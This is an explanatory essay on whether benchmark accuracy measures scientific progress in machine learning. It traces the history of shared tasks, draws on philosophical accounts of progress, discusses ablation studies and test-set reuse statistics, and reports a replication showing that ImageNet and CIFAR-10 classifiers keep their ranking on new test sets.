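# Can predictive accuracy measure scientific progress in machine learning?

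## The question, and how benchmark scores became the usual answer

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Spam filters, machine translation, image recognition and chatbots depend on it. To judge which work moves the field forward, researchers since the late 1980s have relied mostly on how often a program gives the right answer on a shared set of test examples.

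Kiri Wagstaff, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, questioned that habit in the field's own jargon in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012): "what is the field's objective function?" The paper was a short position piece for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and contained no algorithm, theorem or experiment.

An objective function is the quantity that an optimisation procedure is designed to maximise or minimise. For a program that learns to sort pictures, it might be the error on the examples the program learns from. The program contains many adjustable numbers, and training repeatedly changes them slightly in whichever direction reduces that error. Training doesn't optimise for anything the function leaves out, so if the function doesn't include speed, the finished program may be slow even when training has succeeded.

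Wagstaff applied this idea about programs to people. Researchers choose projects, reviewers choose papers and funders choose researchers, so the field as a whole can behave as if it were trying to increase some quantity. Wagstaff thought the field was pursuing performance on isolated data sets, but ought to pursue the concrete effect of machine learning on science and society.

The comparison is loose in one respect, because an algorithm has exactly one written objective function, while a field may have several that conflict or none that its members would accept. Twelve years later, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, quoted Wagstaff's question and still found it open whether machine learning should strive for better performance, impact on society or something else.

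### Training data, test data and the leaderboard

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 photographs, each labelled "frog", "truck" or "ship". The researcher lets a program learn from 800 of them, called the training data, and keeps the other 200 out of training as the test set. The split matters because a program could memorise all 800 training photographs, label every one correctly and still be useless on new ones.

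After training, the program, now called a model, labels the 200 test pictures. It gets 170 right, so its accuracy (the share of right answers) is 85 per cent. Accuracy is the most common measure of predictive performance, which is how well a model's outputs match the right answers on data outside its training set.

A second researcher trains a new method on the same 800 pictures and gets 176 of the 200 right, or 88 per cent. That is six pictures, or three percentage points, better than the older method, which serves as the baseline, the existing method used for comparison. If 85 per cent was the best result anyone had reported on these pictures, it was the state of the art, and the new result replaces it.

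The task becomes a benchmark once the pictures, the split and the scoring rule are fixed and public, so that anyone can enter. The public ranking of results is its leaderboard. In a paper, the same information usually appears as a table, with the methods side by side and the paper's own winning score in bold.

Real benchmarks work the same way. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny, pixelated images in ten classes, including frogs, trucks and ships. More than 15,000 papers report results on it, according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Under the rule the essay describes, anything goes on the training set, and only the ranking on the test set counts. Researchers can therefore compare two methods that have nothing in common by running both on the same test set.

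### How a conference judges a paper

Leaderboards rank models, but other researchers decide which papers get published. In machine learning, the most sought-after places to publish are a few large conferences. One of the largest is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

The main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026) describes how the conference reviews papers. Authors submit anonymous papers with up to nine pages of text. Several reviewers each write a report and give the paper an overall score. The reviewers are researchers, often with their own papers under review at the same conference. In 2025 the scale ran from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), as transcribed by Joanne, a contributor to an online forum about conference reviewing. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then writes a meta-review summarizing the reports. The authors may include new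 results in their reply to the criticisms, but may not revise the paper. The reviewers and area chair discuss the paper, first with the authors and then among themselves. Finally, the area chair and a senior area chair decide whether to accept it.

The details differ at other venues. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024), which cover papers on language processing, define a complete review as three reviews and one meta-review, plus an ethics review if the paper needs one.

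Area chairs use their judgement in weighing the reviews rather than applying reviewers' scores mechanically, and NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells them that this judgement "largely determines our program". Still, NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that accepted papers were generally consistent with reviewers' impressions, and that the chairs looked by hand at many of the exceptions but didn't have time to look at them all. That year the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, just under a quarter.

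This volume affects how closely reviewers can read. ICLR (2026), the International Conference on Learning Representations, counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference, a little over four each. The NeurIPS (2026) timetable gave four weeks for the main review period, from 29 May to 25 June, and five days in July for authors to respond. A reviewer who has a month to read four unfamiliar papers, on top of a job, has good reason to welcome benchmark scores.

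### How the score gained its authority

AI researchers made little use of benchmark scores for about thirty years. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) gives the fullest history of how that changed, based on 45 interviews, archives and a computational analysis of 90,000 papers.

By their account, early AI had many ideas but no way to choose between them. The field took its name and its first programme from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, but its leaders soon pursued different approaches. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted programs that imitated human thinking. John McCarthy favoured formal logic. Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together, while Frank Rosenblatt built networks of artificial neurons. These groups also disagreed about whether to judge an answer by its likeness to the brain, its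 likeness to the mind, its simplicity or its mathematical rigour, and no experiment could settle that. Computers were also too weak for a serious trial, so researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as puzzles and simulated blocks. Success on these rarely carried over to anything larger.

The money came mostly from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which asked few questions. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed the agency's early computing work, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" Programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess what they were paying for. Koch and Peterson quote an official history in which a manager's best evidence was the atmosphere in the room, the speaker's nervousness and the faces of the other grant-holders. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), Kenneth Church recalls that evaluation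 "was not a thing" when he was a graduate student in the late 1970s. Church and Hestness date the change to the 1980s.

A commercial failure ended this period. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, investors put large sums into expert systems, programs that reasoned from if-then rules that specialists had to enter one at a time. The systems did well on narrow tasks but failed on ambitious ones such as medical diagnosis. When the promised advances did not arrive, companies closed and grants and academic posts disappeared, in a downturn known as an AI winter.

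Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had written in 1969 that it attracted funders in much the same way as schemes for "turning water into gasoline". When Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, wanted to support speech research again in 1985, he therefore proposed a competition that would immediately show what DARPA's money had bought. Each team would build a program to transcribe speech, and the organisers would run it on recordings that no team had seen. The program that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. The arrangement became known as the common task framework. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, lists its parts as a formal quantitative metric, a body of shared training data and an open competition.

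Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that uses data to estimate which words most probably produced a given stretch of sound. The statistical model won narrowly that year and by a wide margin the next, when five more teams joined.

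Everyone involved knew that the measure was crude. It ignored meaning, so a misheard "the" counted as much as a misheard "not". Yet it did what years of argument had not, and weakened linguists' objection to hidden Markov models. John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's entry, remembered linguists dismissing the models as "dumb engineering". That objection had been hard to answer while each side chose its own demonstrations, but it was much harder to sustain after two losses on fresh recordings under one scoring rule.

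Benchmarks predate DARPA's use of them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay traces them to the late 1950s, with some activity in the 1960s, a lapse in the 1970s and a return in the late 1980s. What was new under DARPA was that the funder chose the task, held the test data and attached money to the result.

Koch and Peterson describe the change as a move from organic to formal evaluation. Most basic science relies on organic evaluation, in which a few peers review a paper and other researchers then use the idea or ignore it. Nobody directs this process, which may take years and weighs many values at once, including novelty, robustness, cost and explanatory power. In formal evaluation, a central body chooses one or a few values in advance and standardises the test, so the results come quickly and leave little room for dispute. Most sciences use both. Microbiologists can take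 years to judge a theory about a bacterium, but once the theory becomes the basis of a treatment, people want a clear result from a trial. Koch and Peterson think AI was unusual because formal evaluation took over without a settled basic science to support it.

| | Organic evaluation | Formal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Peers across the field, with no central authority | A central body that sets the task and the rule |
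| What counts | Many values, weighed against each other | One value or a few, fixed beforehand |
| How fast | Months to years | As soon as the test has run |
| Typical form | Peer review, citation, adoption by other researchers | Benchmark, competition, clinical trial |

Funders had the most obvious reasons to like the new system, which let them judge the return on their investment without trusting the grant-holders. A speaker at the 2011 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) said that the common tasks began as an attempt to prevent fraud. Church and Hestness go further, saying that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

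Benchmarks brought researchers money in a lean period, but they also had other benefits. The same AAAS speaker thought the most important might be lower barriers to entry and faster scientific communication, since a newcomer with a good method no longer needed a famous supervisor to get attention. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues are otherwise critical of the system in *Position* (2026), but they grant that shared tasks made results directly comparable across laboratories and let the field grow without first resolving what intelligence is. Leaderboards also gave a rough idea of how large an advance was, since a sudden jump looked different from a long run of small gains.

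Researchers lost independence because DARPA now decided which problems mattered and how to divide them into measurable pieces. One speech researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again". It is also hard to say how much of the later progress the competitions caused, partly because much of the testimony comes from people who ran them or took part. Even the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) summary of an article that Wayne co-wrote credits several years of steady funding, larger data collections and rapidly growing computing power alongside the common task method.

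The practice still spread from speech to language processing, information retrieval and computer vision, soon without DARPA's involvement. Its most famous result came in a 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection that then held 1.3 million labelled photographs. AlexNet, a neural network, beat every rival by more than ten percentage points. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989. The main novelty was training on graphics cards, which allowed its makers to go from about 10,000 adjustable numbers to 60 million. A reviewer looking for new theory might have passed over it, but its score was impossible to ignore, and within a year research on neural networks had surged. This is about the strongest case in the history for judging research by a single number. Koch and Peterson also see it as the start of a "monoculture" of ever-larger networks. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*,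 a later version of their history, adds that these networks were so opaque that peers found them harder to judge in the old way, which made the field rely even more on benchmarks.

By then the two systems had merged, in that reviewers had come to use formal scores in peer review, the standard instrument of organic evaluation. According to Koch and Peterson, state-of-the-art results had replaced theoretical novelty as the requirement for acceptance at major conferences, though they might not be enough on their own.

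Conference guidelines still ask reviewers to consider older criteria such as novelty, significance, relevance and soundness. To judge these, a reviewer has to know the earlier literature and guess what other people will do with the paper. Two competent reviewers may guess differently, but both will read the same score of 88 per cent from a results table. Karl and colleagues argue that predictive performance has become an "easily measurable stand-in" for the worth that the guidelines try to describe, though they do not accuse reviewers of ignoring the guidelines. The value of such a proxy depends on how closely it tracks the harder-to-measure quality it replaces.

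## Deciding what kind of progress a result claims

When a method raises accuracy from 85 to 88 per cent, a reader needs to know what kind of progress this would be before asking whether the gain is real or large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) explains that progress, unlike mere change, is relative to a goal. Science can progress by attracting more money, building better instruments or training more skilled people, but the philosophical debate is mostly about cognitive progress, which means improvement in what science has found out.

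### Four accounts of scientific progress

*Scientific Progress*, by the philosopher Dellsén, introduces the debate with the history of the atom. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J. J. Thomson found electrons inside them, Ernest Rutherford concluded that most of the mass sits in a nucleus, and Niels Bohr allowed electrons to gain or lose energy only in fixed amounts. Most people would call each step progress. But all four theories were, strictly speaking, false, so progress can't just mean replacing false theories with true ones.

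Karl Popper and Ilkka Niiniluoto held that science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth. Niiniluoto scores each theory from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the complete true description, and counts a change of theory as progress if the new theory scores higher. Nobody knows that description, so scientists can only estimate a theory's score, by averaging the scores it would get under each possible truth, weighted by that truth's probability given the evidence. Critics object that the ranking of two theories can change with the language used to state them.

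Under this account, a program that labels 176 of 200 test pictures correctly has produced a list of labels closer to the truth than one that labels 170 correctly. But its rule for recognising frogs may be no closer to what makes something a frog, because the rule might rely on green backgrounds.

Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan defined scientific progress by problems solved. Laudan counted the problems a theory solves, weighted them by importance, and subtracted the difficulties it leaves or creates. For example, Bohr's theory of the atom explained why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which Rutherford's could not. Benchmark scores fit this account best because they are close to a count of solved problems. They also meet Laudan's requirement that scientists be able to tell when they have reached a goal. He rejected truth as the aim of science because he thought it failed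 this requirement.

It is harder to say what counts as one problem. The six extra pictures could count as six solved problems or as a slightly better attempt at one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about Newton's mechanics, which could be said to solve one problem, the orbit of Mars, or infinitely many, the position of Mars at each moment.

Alexander Bird raises a more serious objection to Laudan's view, which let each research tradition decide which problems were genuine. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory of how it did so would have solved a problem by Oresme's standards, but it would not have been progress. Similarly, a field could get steadily better at a benchmark task that corresponds to nothing anyone needs to know or do.

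Bird himself thinks that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, which has to be true, believed and justified. A sound experiment adds the knowledge that this method got 176 of these 200 pictures right. It takes more evidence to know that the method is better in general. If the method got the six extra pictures right because of a lucky random start, the general claim is unjustified even if it is true.

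Dellsén favours defining scientific progress as growth in understanding, meaning the ability to explain things correctly and predict them reliably. On this view, scientists can gain knowledge without making progress, for example by recording a correlation that arose by chance. A higher score can be evidence of better prediction, but a results table alone does not show why the new method works.

### Why the best predictor need not be the truest model

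The split between prediction and explanation has a long history in statistics. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described nature as a black box that turns measurements into outcomes. Most statisticians assumed a formula for the inside of the box, fitted it to the data and drew conclusions from its terms. A minority, which included machine learning researchers, treated the inside as unknown and judged a model only by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman, who belonged to this minority, estimated that it made up 2 per cent of statisticians.

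Breiman argued that accurate prediction was also the better route to information about nature. In one example, he used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables for each. Logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each variable a weight, misclassified 17.4 per cent of held-out patients, which was little better than the 20.6 per cent error from predicting that everyone would survive. A random forest, in which many randomly varied decision trees vote on the answer, cut the error to 12.3 per cent.

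The two methods also disagreed about which variables mattered. The regression weights pointed to variables 7 and 11, but a regression using only those two had an error of 22.9 per cent, worse than predicting survival for everyone. To find which variables the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among held-out patients and measured how much the error grew. It grew most for variables 12 and 17. A regression on variable 12 alone had an error of 15.7 per cent, lower than that of the regression on all 19 variables. Anyone who trusted the first regression's weights without checking its predictions would have drawn the wrong medical conclusion.

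This is good evidence that a model that predicts badly is a poor guide to nature. But Breiman also showed that good prediction doesn't settle which model is right. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and many of the resulting models will usually have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. Each model uses a different set of variables, so each leads to a different conclusion about what matters. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starts, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

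A false model can even predict better than the true one. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows why with a standard formula for the average squared error on a new case:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that no model can remove. Bias is the error caused by giving the model the wrong form. Variance is the error caused by estimating the model from a limited sample, since another sample would give somewhat different estimates.

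Suppose wheat yield depends strongly on rainfall and weakly on soil acidity, and a researcher has data from only 20 fields. The true model includes both causes, so its bias is zero, but 20 fields are too few to estimate the weak effect precisely. If the noise is 10 and the model's variance is 4, its expected error is 14. A model that ignores acidity is false, which adds a squared bias of 1, but it has less to estimate, so its variance might be only 2. Its expected error would then be 13, lower than the true model's. With data from thousands of fields, both variances would shrink towards zero while the bias remained, so the true model would predict better.

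When data are scarce, the false model is the better choice for forecasting the harvest, but it can't help a farmer decide whether to treat the soil, because it leaves out the cause the farmer is asking about. Shmueli writes that researchers who want to explain try to keep bias low so that the model represents the theory faithfully. Those who want to predict try to minimise bias and variance together, and may give up some theoretical accuracy.

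Shmueli still sees scientific uses for prediction. A very accurate predictor shows how predictable something is, and if the best explanation predicts it far less accurately, there is more to discover. Prediction is also a straightforward way to test theories. Fields that neglect it have problems too. Shmueli and Koppius searched 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals and found 52 with predictive claims, of which only seven had built or tested predictions properly.

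How much a small gain in accuracy means also depends on the data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, distinguishes problems with noisy outcomes from problems without them. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so models can keep getting more accurate, and very complex neural networks have performed best in vision and language. Whether a patient relapses or a cable fails, however, depends partly on chance. Rudin argues that on most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes, many different models reach about the same accuracy, and some are simple enough to read.

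Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes from data that included dispatchers' typed notes and records of cables dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could understand the regression. Their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate overall. Meanwhile, papers were full of tables showing tiny gains in accuracy that, in Rudin's words, everyone knew were "a bit suspect". On noisy problems, a model that people can understand may therefore be a larger advance than one that scores half a point higher.

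### A ladder of claims

Authors rarely say which account of progress they have in mind, but their wording usually shows how much they are claiming. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026) ranks such claims in five levels, from lowest to highest: numerical, comparative, mechanistic, generalisation and problem progress. Each level needs evidence that the one below it doesn't supply.

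A hypothetical paper presents a neural network that brightens photographs taken in dim light. The benchmark pairs a dark photograph of each scene with a normally exposed one, and the network has to turn the first into the second. The score, in decibels, measures how closely the result matches the normal photograph, pixel by pixel. The previous best score was 23.0, and the new network gets 23.4.

The numerical claim is that the network's outputs score 23.4. To check it, another researcher needs the outputs, the reference photographs and the exact scoring procedure.

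The comparative claim is that the network beats existing methods. To support it, the authors have to run the older methods with the same training data, computing power and effort spent adjusting settings. They should also repeat the runs if chance could account for a difference of 0.4 decibels. Qiu thinks a leaderboard normally establishes no more than these first two claims. A method is "state of the art" only relative to a dataset, a measure, a set of resources and a date.

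Suppose the authors add that the score rose because of a new component that estimates how light falls across the scene. This is a mechanistic claim, so they need experiments that separate the component's effect from the effects of their other changes.

Researchers who call a method "robust" are claiming that it generalises, so they need to test it on other cameras, scenes and collections of photographs. The LOL benchmark, for example, has 500 pairs of photographs but keeps only 15 for testing, so even an excellent score reflects performance under few conditions.

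The highest-level claim might be that the network helps biologists identify animals photographed at dusk. This is a claim of problem progress, and the natural test is whether biologists identify more animals correctly in real dusk photographs with the network than without it. A closer match to a reference photograph doesn't guarantee that they will. Some benchmarks use normal photographs that someone has darkened artificially, which leaves most of the information in the file, whereas a camera working in real darkness may never have recorded it. A network trained on artificially darkened photographs can become very good at undoing the darkening and still fail at dusk. It can also fill the shadows with convincing stripes that the animal doesn't have, which might be acceptable in an advertisement but not when a biologist needs to identify the animal.

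According to Qiu, a paper can also make problem progress without improving a score. For example, it could show that several very different networks all fail below a certain light level, which would suggest that the camera needs to change rather than the network.

The ladder helps check whether the evidence matches the claim, but a result need not meet the rungs in order. A tool can help biologists for years before anyone knows which component makes it work, so a paper can have good evidence for the top rung and none for the middle one. Qiu presents the scheme as a reasoned proposal rather than the result of a survey, and illustrates it with two areas of image processing.

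### Finding the source of a gain

The mechanistic claim needs the most care because a results table can make it look already supported. Readers see the best score beside the new method's name and naturally credit the idea in the name. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that authors too often propose many changes at once without finding out which produced the gain. They suspected that peer review encouraged this by rewarding technical novelty. A new design looks more like a contribution than a longer search for good settings does.

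The usual remedy is an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component at a time, train the system again and compare the scores. Suppose the authors of the dim-light paper made three changes to the old network. They added the new lighting component, trained for longer and used extra photographs. Their ablation might look like this:

| Version | Score (decibels) |
|---|---|
| Old network | 23.0 |
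| New network with all three changes | 23.4 |
| Without the lighting component | 23.3 |
| Without the longer training | 23.1 |
| Without the extra photographs | 23.4 |

Removing the component named in the paper's title lowers the score by 0.1 decibels, while removing the longer training lowers it by 0.3. The paper should then also report how the old network scores with the longer training. If it reaches 23.3, most of the improvement was available without the new design, and the paper's explanation of its 23.4 is mostly wrong even though the score itself is correct.

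Lipton and Steinhardt describe a series of published improvements in language models that researchers had credited to complex new designs. Melis and colleagues compared these designs on equal terms, carefully tuning the hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as how large a change the program makes at each step. The LSTM, a network for text and other sequences that had hardly changed since 1997, scored best. The published scores were real, but better tuning had produced the gains, so anyone who had spent those years refining the new designs had been working on something that didn't cause them.

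Ablation results can be misleading. If two components do the same job, removing either one makes little difference, and a reader may wrongly conclude that neither matters. In Breiman's hepatitis data, for example, variables 12 and 17 were so closely related that the forest did as well with either one as with both. Researchers can catch this by removing components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and they have to retrain the system for each one. Results can also be misleading if researchers tuned the settings for the full system, because this puts every reduced version at a disadvantage.

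Lipton and Steinhardt therefore say that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it sometimes takes too much computation to be practical. Researchers can also learn why a system works by changing its inputs in controlled ways or by studying its mistakes.

An ablation can show that a component matters without showing why. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training, brought real improvements. Its inventors attributed them to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", a term that Lipton and Steinhardt say was never defined precisely enough to test. Later work suggested that the explanation was wrong, but by then another paper had repeated it as well known. Because the improvements were real, the technique was progress all along by Kuhn's and Laudan's standard, but by Dellsén's much of the work of explaining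 them remained.

Some of this has become easier to check since 2018. Rudin recalls that researchers didn't publish their code in the years of tiny gains. Qiu describes a field in which a student can download shared code, trained models and data and soon have a full table of results, so outsiders can often run the ablation that a paper left out. But in 2026 Qiu still warns that a small gain may come from a larger network, longer training, chance or more tuning, and still asks authors to tune their baselines fairly. Qiu relies on professional experience and informal conversations, which suggest that the problem persists but can't show how common it is.

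### When solving the task is the progress

One good reply is that much of machine learning is engineering, and engineers aim to make things work. A patient benefits when a program reads their scan correctly, even if no one can say which component was responsible. Some philosophers would count such practical success as scientific progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Heather Douglas, who rejects the division between pure and applied science and defines progress by the increased capacity "to predict, control, manipulate, and intervene". Nicholas Rescher similarly judges progress by success in applications.

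One of Breiman's consulting projects shows how strong this position can be. The US Environmental Protection Agency needed to screen thousands of compounds a year for toxicity. It could measure a compound's mass spectrum, a kind of chemical fingerprint, quickly and cheaply, but only trained chemists could work out the structure from it, and there were too few of them. The agency wanted to know whether a program could at least detect chlorine, which many toxic compounds contain. Breiman's team had 30,000 compounds of known structure, trained a decision tree on 25,000 and tested it on the other 5,000. The tree was right 95 per cent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. The agency needed a reliable detector, and the test score measured almost exactly that, so an ablation would have added little to the result's value.

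A project can also fail by the same standard. Breiman tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles using seven years of data and more than 450 weather variables, but the forecasts gave too many false alarms in the two years set aside for testing. He called the project a failure and did not defend it by citing what the team had learned.

The encyclopedia's objection to Douglas and Rescher is that they in effect reduce scientific progress to technological progress, but an engineer may not mind that. The engineering defence holds only if the benchmark is the task that people want solved, or very close to it. The chlorine test met this condition because the test compounds were much like those the agency would screen, whereas the artificially darkened photographs do not meet it. Engineers also have a practical reason to care which component produced an improvement, since a team that credits the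 wrong one will build its next system around it.

Theoretical computer science now faces an extreme version of this question. Its results are usually proofs, which are either correct or not, so there is no dispute over benchmarks. But according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, written for the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding them. As an experiment, the conference has limited each author to five submissions, made the papers and their authors' names public, and required a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, regardless of the paper's technical merits.

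The organisers have decided that a correct proof is no longer enough for a place at the conference if its authors can't explain it. Their reasons are partly practical. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 on STOC's website has 1,665. The organisers also want speakers who can answer questions about their own papers. They don't deny that a correct proof is progress, and by the problem-solving account it plainly is, whoever or whatever wrote it.

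## What a benchmark score can establish

A score of 88 per cent on 200 pictures establishes only how well a program did on those 200. People care about the score because they expect the program to do about as well on new pictures. Statistical theory gives little support for that expectation once thousands of researchers share the same test pictures. Benchmarks have nevertheless worked well in practice, at least for ranking models. Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues this at length in a book that Princeton University Press scheduled for October 2026.

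### Why one number speeds up research

Machine learning's working principle, which Hardt calls the "iron rule", is that a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. The method can come from anywhere, including a theory, a loose analogy with the brain or a programming accident. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, traces this freedom back to the 1940s and describes the benchmark as the only check on it.

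When methods are judged by their benchmark scores, researchers can try any idea, but it has to produce good results. This protects unfashionable work, as it did the hidden Markov models that linguists had dismissed.

Progress under such a rule can also be fast. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, credits three habits that matured together over about a decade. Researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on challenges with a fixed measure and a public leaderboard. He calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher who hears of a new result can rerun the experiment within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score rises. If it does, everyone else can start from the improved version the next day.

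Donoho tests the argument by considering what happens when one practice is missing. Without a challenge, researchers can rerun each other's analyses but have no agreed task to improve on. Without shared code, they can see who won but can't build on the winning method, which was the problem with the million-dollar Netflix challenge that ended in 2009. Without shared data, as in much clinical research, outsiders can't check the result.

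Donoho praises the benchmark score for "boiling down an entire research contribution essentially to a single number". That number gives strangers in different countries the same result to care about and reproduce.

Donoho even says that if deep learning had not taken off in 2012, some other technique would have played the same part. As evidence, Donoho cites earlier contests that brought face, fingerprint and voice recognition to human level with older techniques. The claim is hard to test because the same years brought two other changes that Donoho describes, an enormous increase in computing power and billions of dollars in investment. Donoho also doesn't think competition is enough by itself. Some contests are so close that random tweaks can win by luck, so other researchers have to inspect and reuse the code to find out which advances were real.

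Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher who has also written about frictionless reproducibility, shares the enthusiasm. In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), he calls the three habits "powerful tools to mitigate uncertainty" and complains that people around the field would rather invent more statistical tests than find out why the practice works so well. The existing statistics at least show why that question is hard.

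### How many models one test set can judge

A model's true accuracy is the share of right answers it would give on an endless supply of pictures from the same source. Its test accuracy is an estimate of that share from n pictures. If someone fixes the model before looking at the test set, the chance that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), a bound that shrinks exponentially as n grows.

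A benchmark has to judge many models, so the margin must hold for all of them at once. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech (2024) give the usual extra step, the union bound. The chance that at least one of k estimates goes wrong is no larger than the k separate chances added together, so it is at most 2ke^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small risk δ and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

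CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures. With a 5 per cent risk of being wrong (δ = 0.05), the margin of error for one model is 1.4 percentage points. For 15,000 models, about one for every paper that reports a CIFAR-10 result, it is 2.6 points. The margin depends on the number of models only through a logarithm, so going from one model to 15,000 less than doubles it. The number of pictures matters much more. With 200 pictures, the margin for a single model is almost ten points.

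The formula justifies reusing a test set only if researchers chose all 15,000 models without knowing how any of them had scored. In reality they read the leaderboard, copy what worked and try again, so information about the test set leaks into the next model.

A deliberately silly strategy shows how bad this can get. Someone submits 1,000 lists of coin-toss answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each list scores close to 50 per cent, but by luck some score 50.4 and others 49.6. The person keeps the lists that scored above 50 per cent, reverses every answer in those that scored below, and then answers each question by a majority vote of all 1,000 lists. The small advantages add up, and the vote gets about 60 per cent of the test questions right. On new questions it gets 50 per cent, because its answers are still random guesses. The formula gave a margin of 2.3 points for 1,000 models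 fixed in advance, but the vote's test score is off by ten.

When researchers choose models based on earlier scores, the error in a score can grow like √(k/n) instead of √(ln(k)/n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of test examples (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*). With 15,000 models and 10,000 pictures, √(k/n) is more than 1, or over 100 percentage points, so it puts no useful limit on how far a score can be from the true accuracy.

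Statisticians therefore advised keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet, where people have downloaded the popular ones millions of times. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and says that they shouldn't have worked. But the theory describes only the worst case, so researchers had to make new test sets to find out what had actually happened.

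### What happened on new pictures

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after both had been heavily used for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they made a test set of 2,000 new pictures from the same larger collection, and two graduate students on the team did the labelling, as students had for the originals.

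For ImageNet, the team collected photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and picked out those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture. The team then chose 10,000 pictures that workers had picked about as often as they picked the originals, and removed any with wrong labels.

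If years of competition had only fitted models to the quirks of the old test images, the newest models should have lost most of their lead on the new images, because they had been through the most rounds of trial and error.

| Benchmark and model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, early neural network (cudaconvnet) | 88.5% | 77.5% |
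| ImageNet, best model (PNASNet) | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse on the new test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. When a model is counted as correct if the right label is among its top five guesses, the drop on ImageNet was equal to about five years of progress. The best model's original score of 83 per cent had greatly overstated its accuracy on new images.

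Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and the newer models' leads grew, whereas overfitting to the original images should have shrunk them. The best model beat the early network by 9.9 points on the original CIFAR-10 images and by 18 on the new ones. Across all the models, each point gained on the original test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

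Recht and colleagues split the fall in accuracy into three possible parts: bad luck in drawing the new sample, adaptation to the old test set, and a real difference between the old and new pictures. With 10,000 pictures, luck could account for only about one point. If adaptation were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they didn't. So it seems the new pictures were slightly harder.

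To check, the team made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. On the set made from the pictures that workers had picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. On the main new set, it was 11.8 points lower. All the pictures came from Flickr and had correct labels. The difference of about 14 points between the two new sets was as large as the spread between almost all the neural networks in the study that came after AlexNet. A detail of data cleaning that few readers would notice can therefore change a score as much as years of research.

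Reusing the test set may still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. If so, the models' ranking would have stayed the same and this experiment could not have detected the inflation. That would hardly matter to someone choosing between two models, but it would matter to someone who needs to know how often a model will be wrong.

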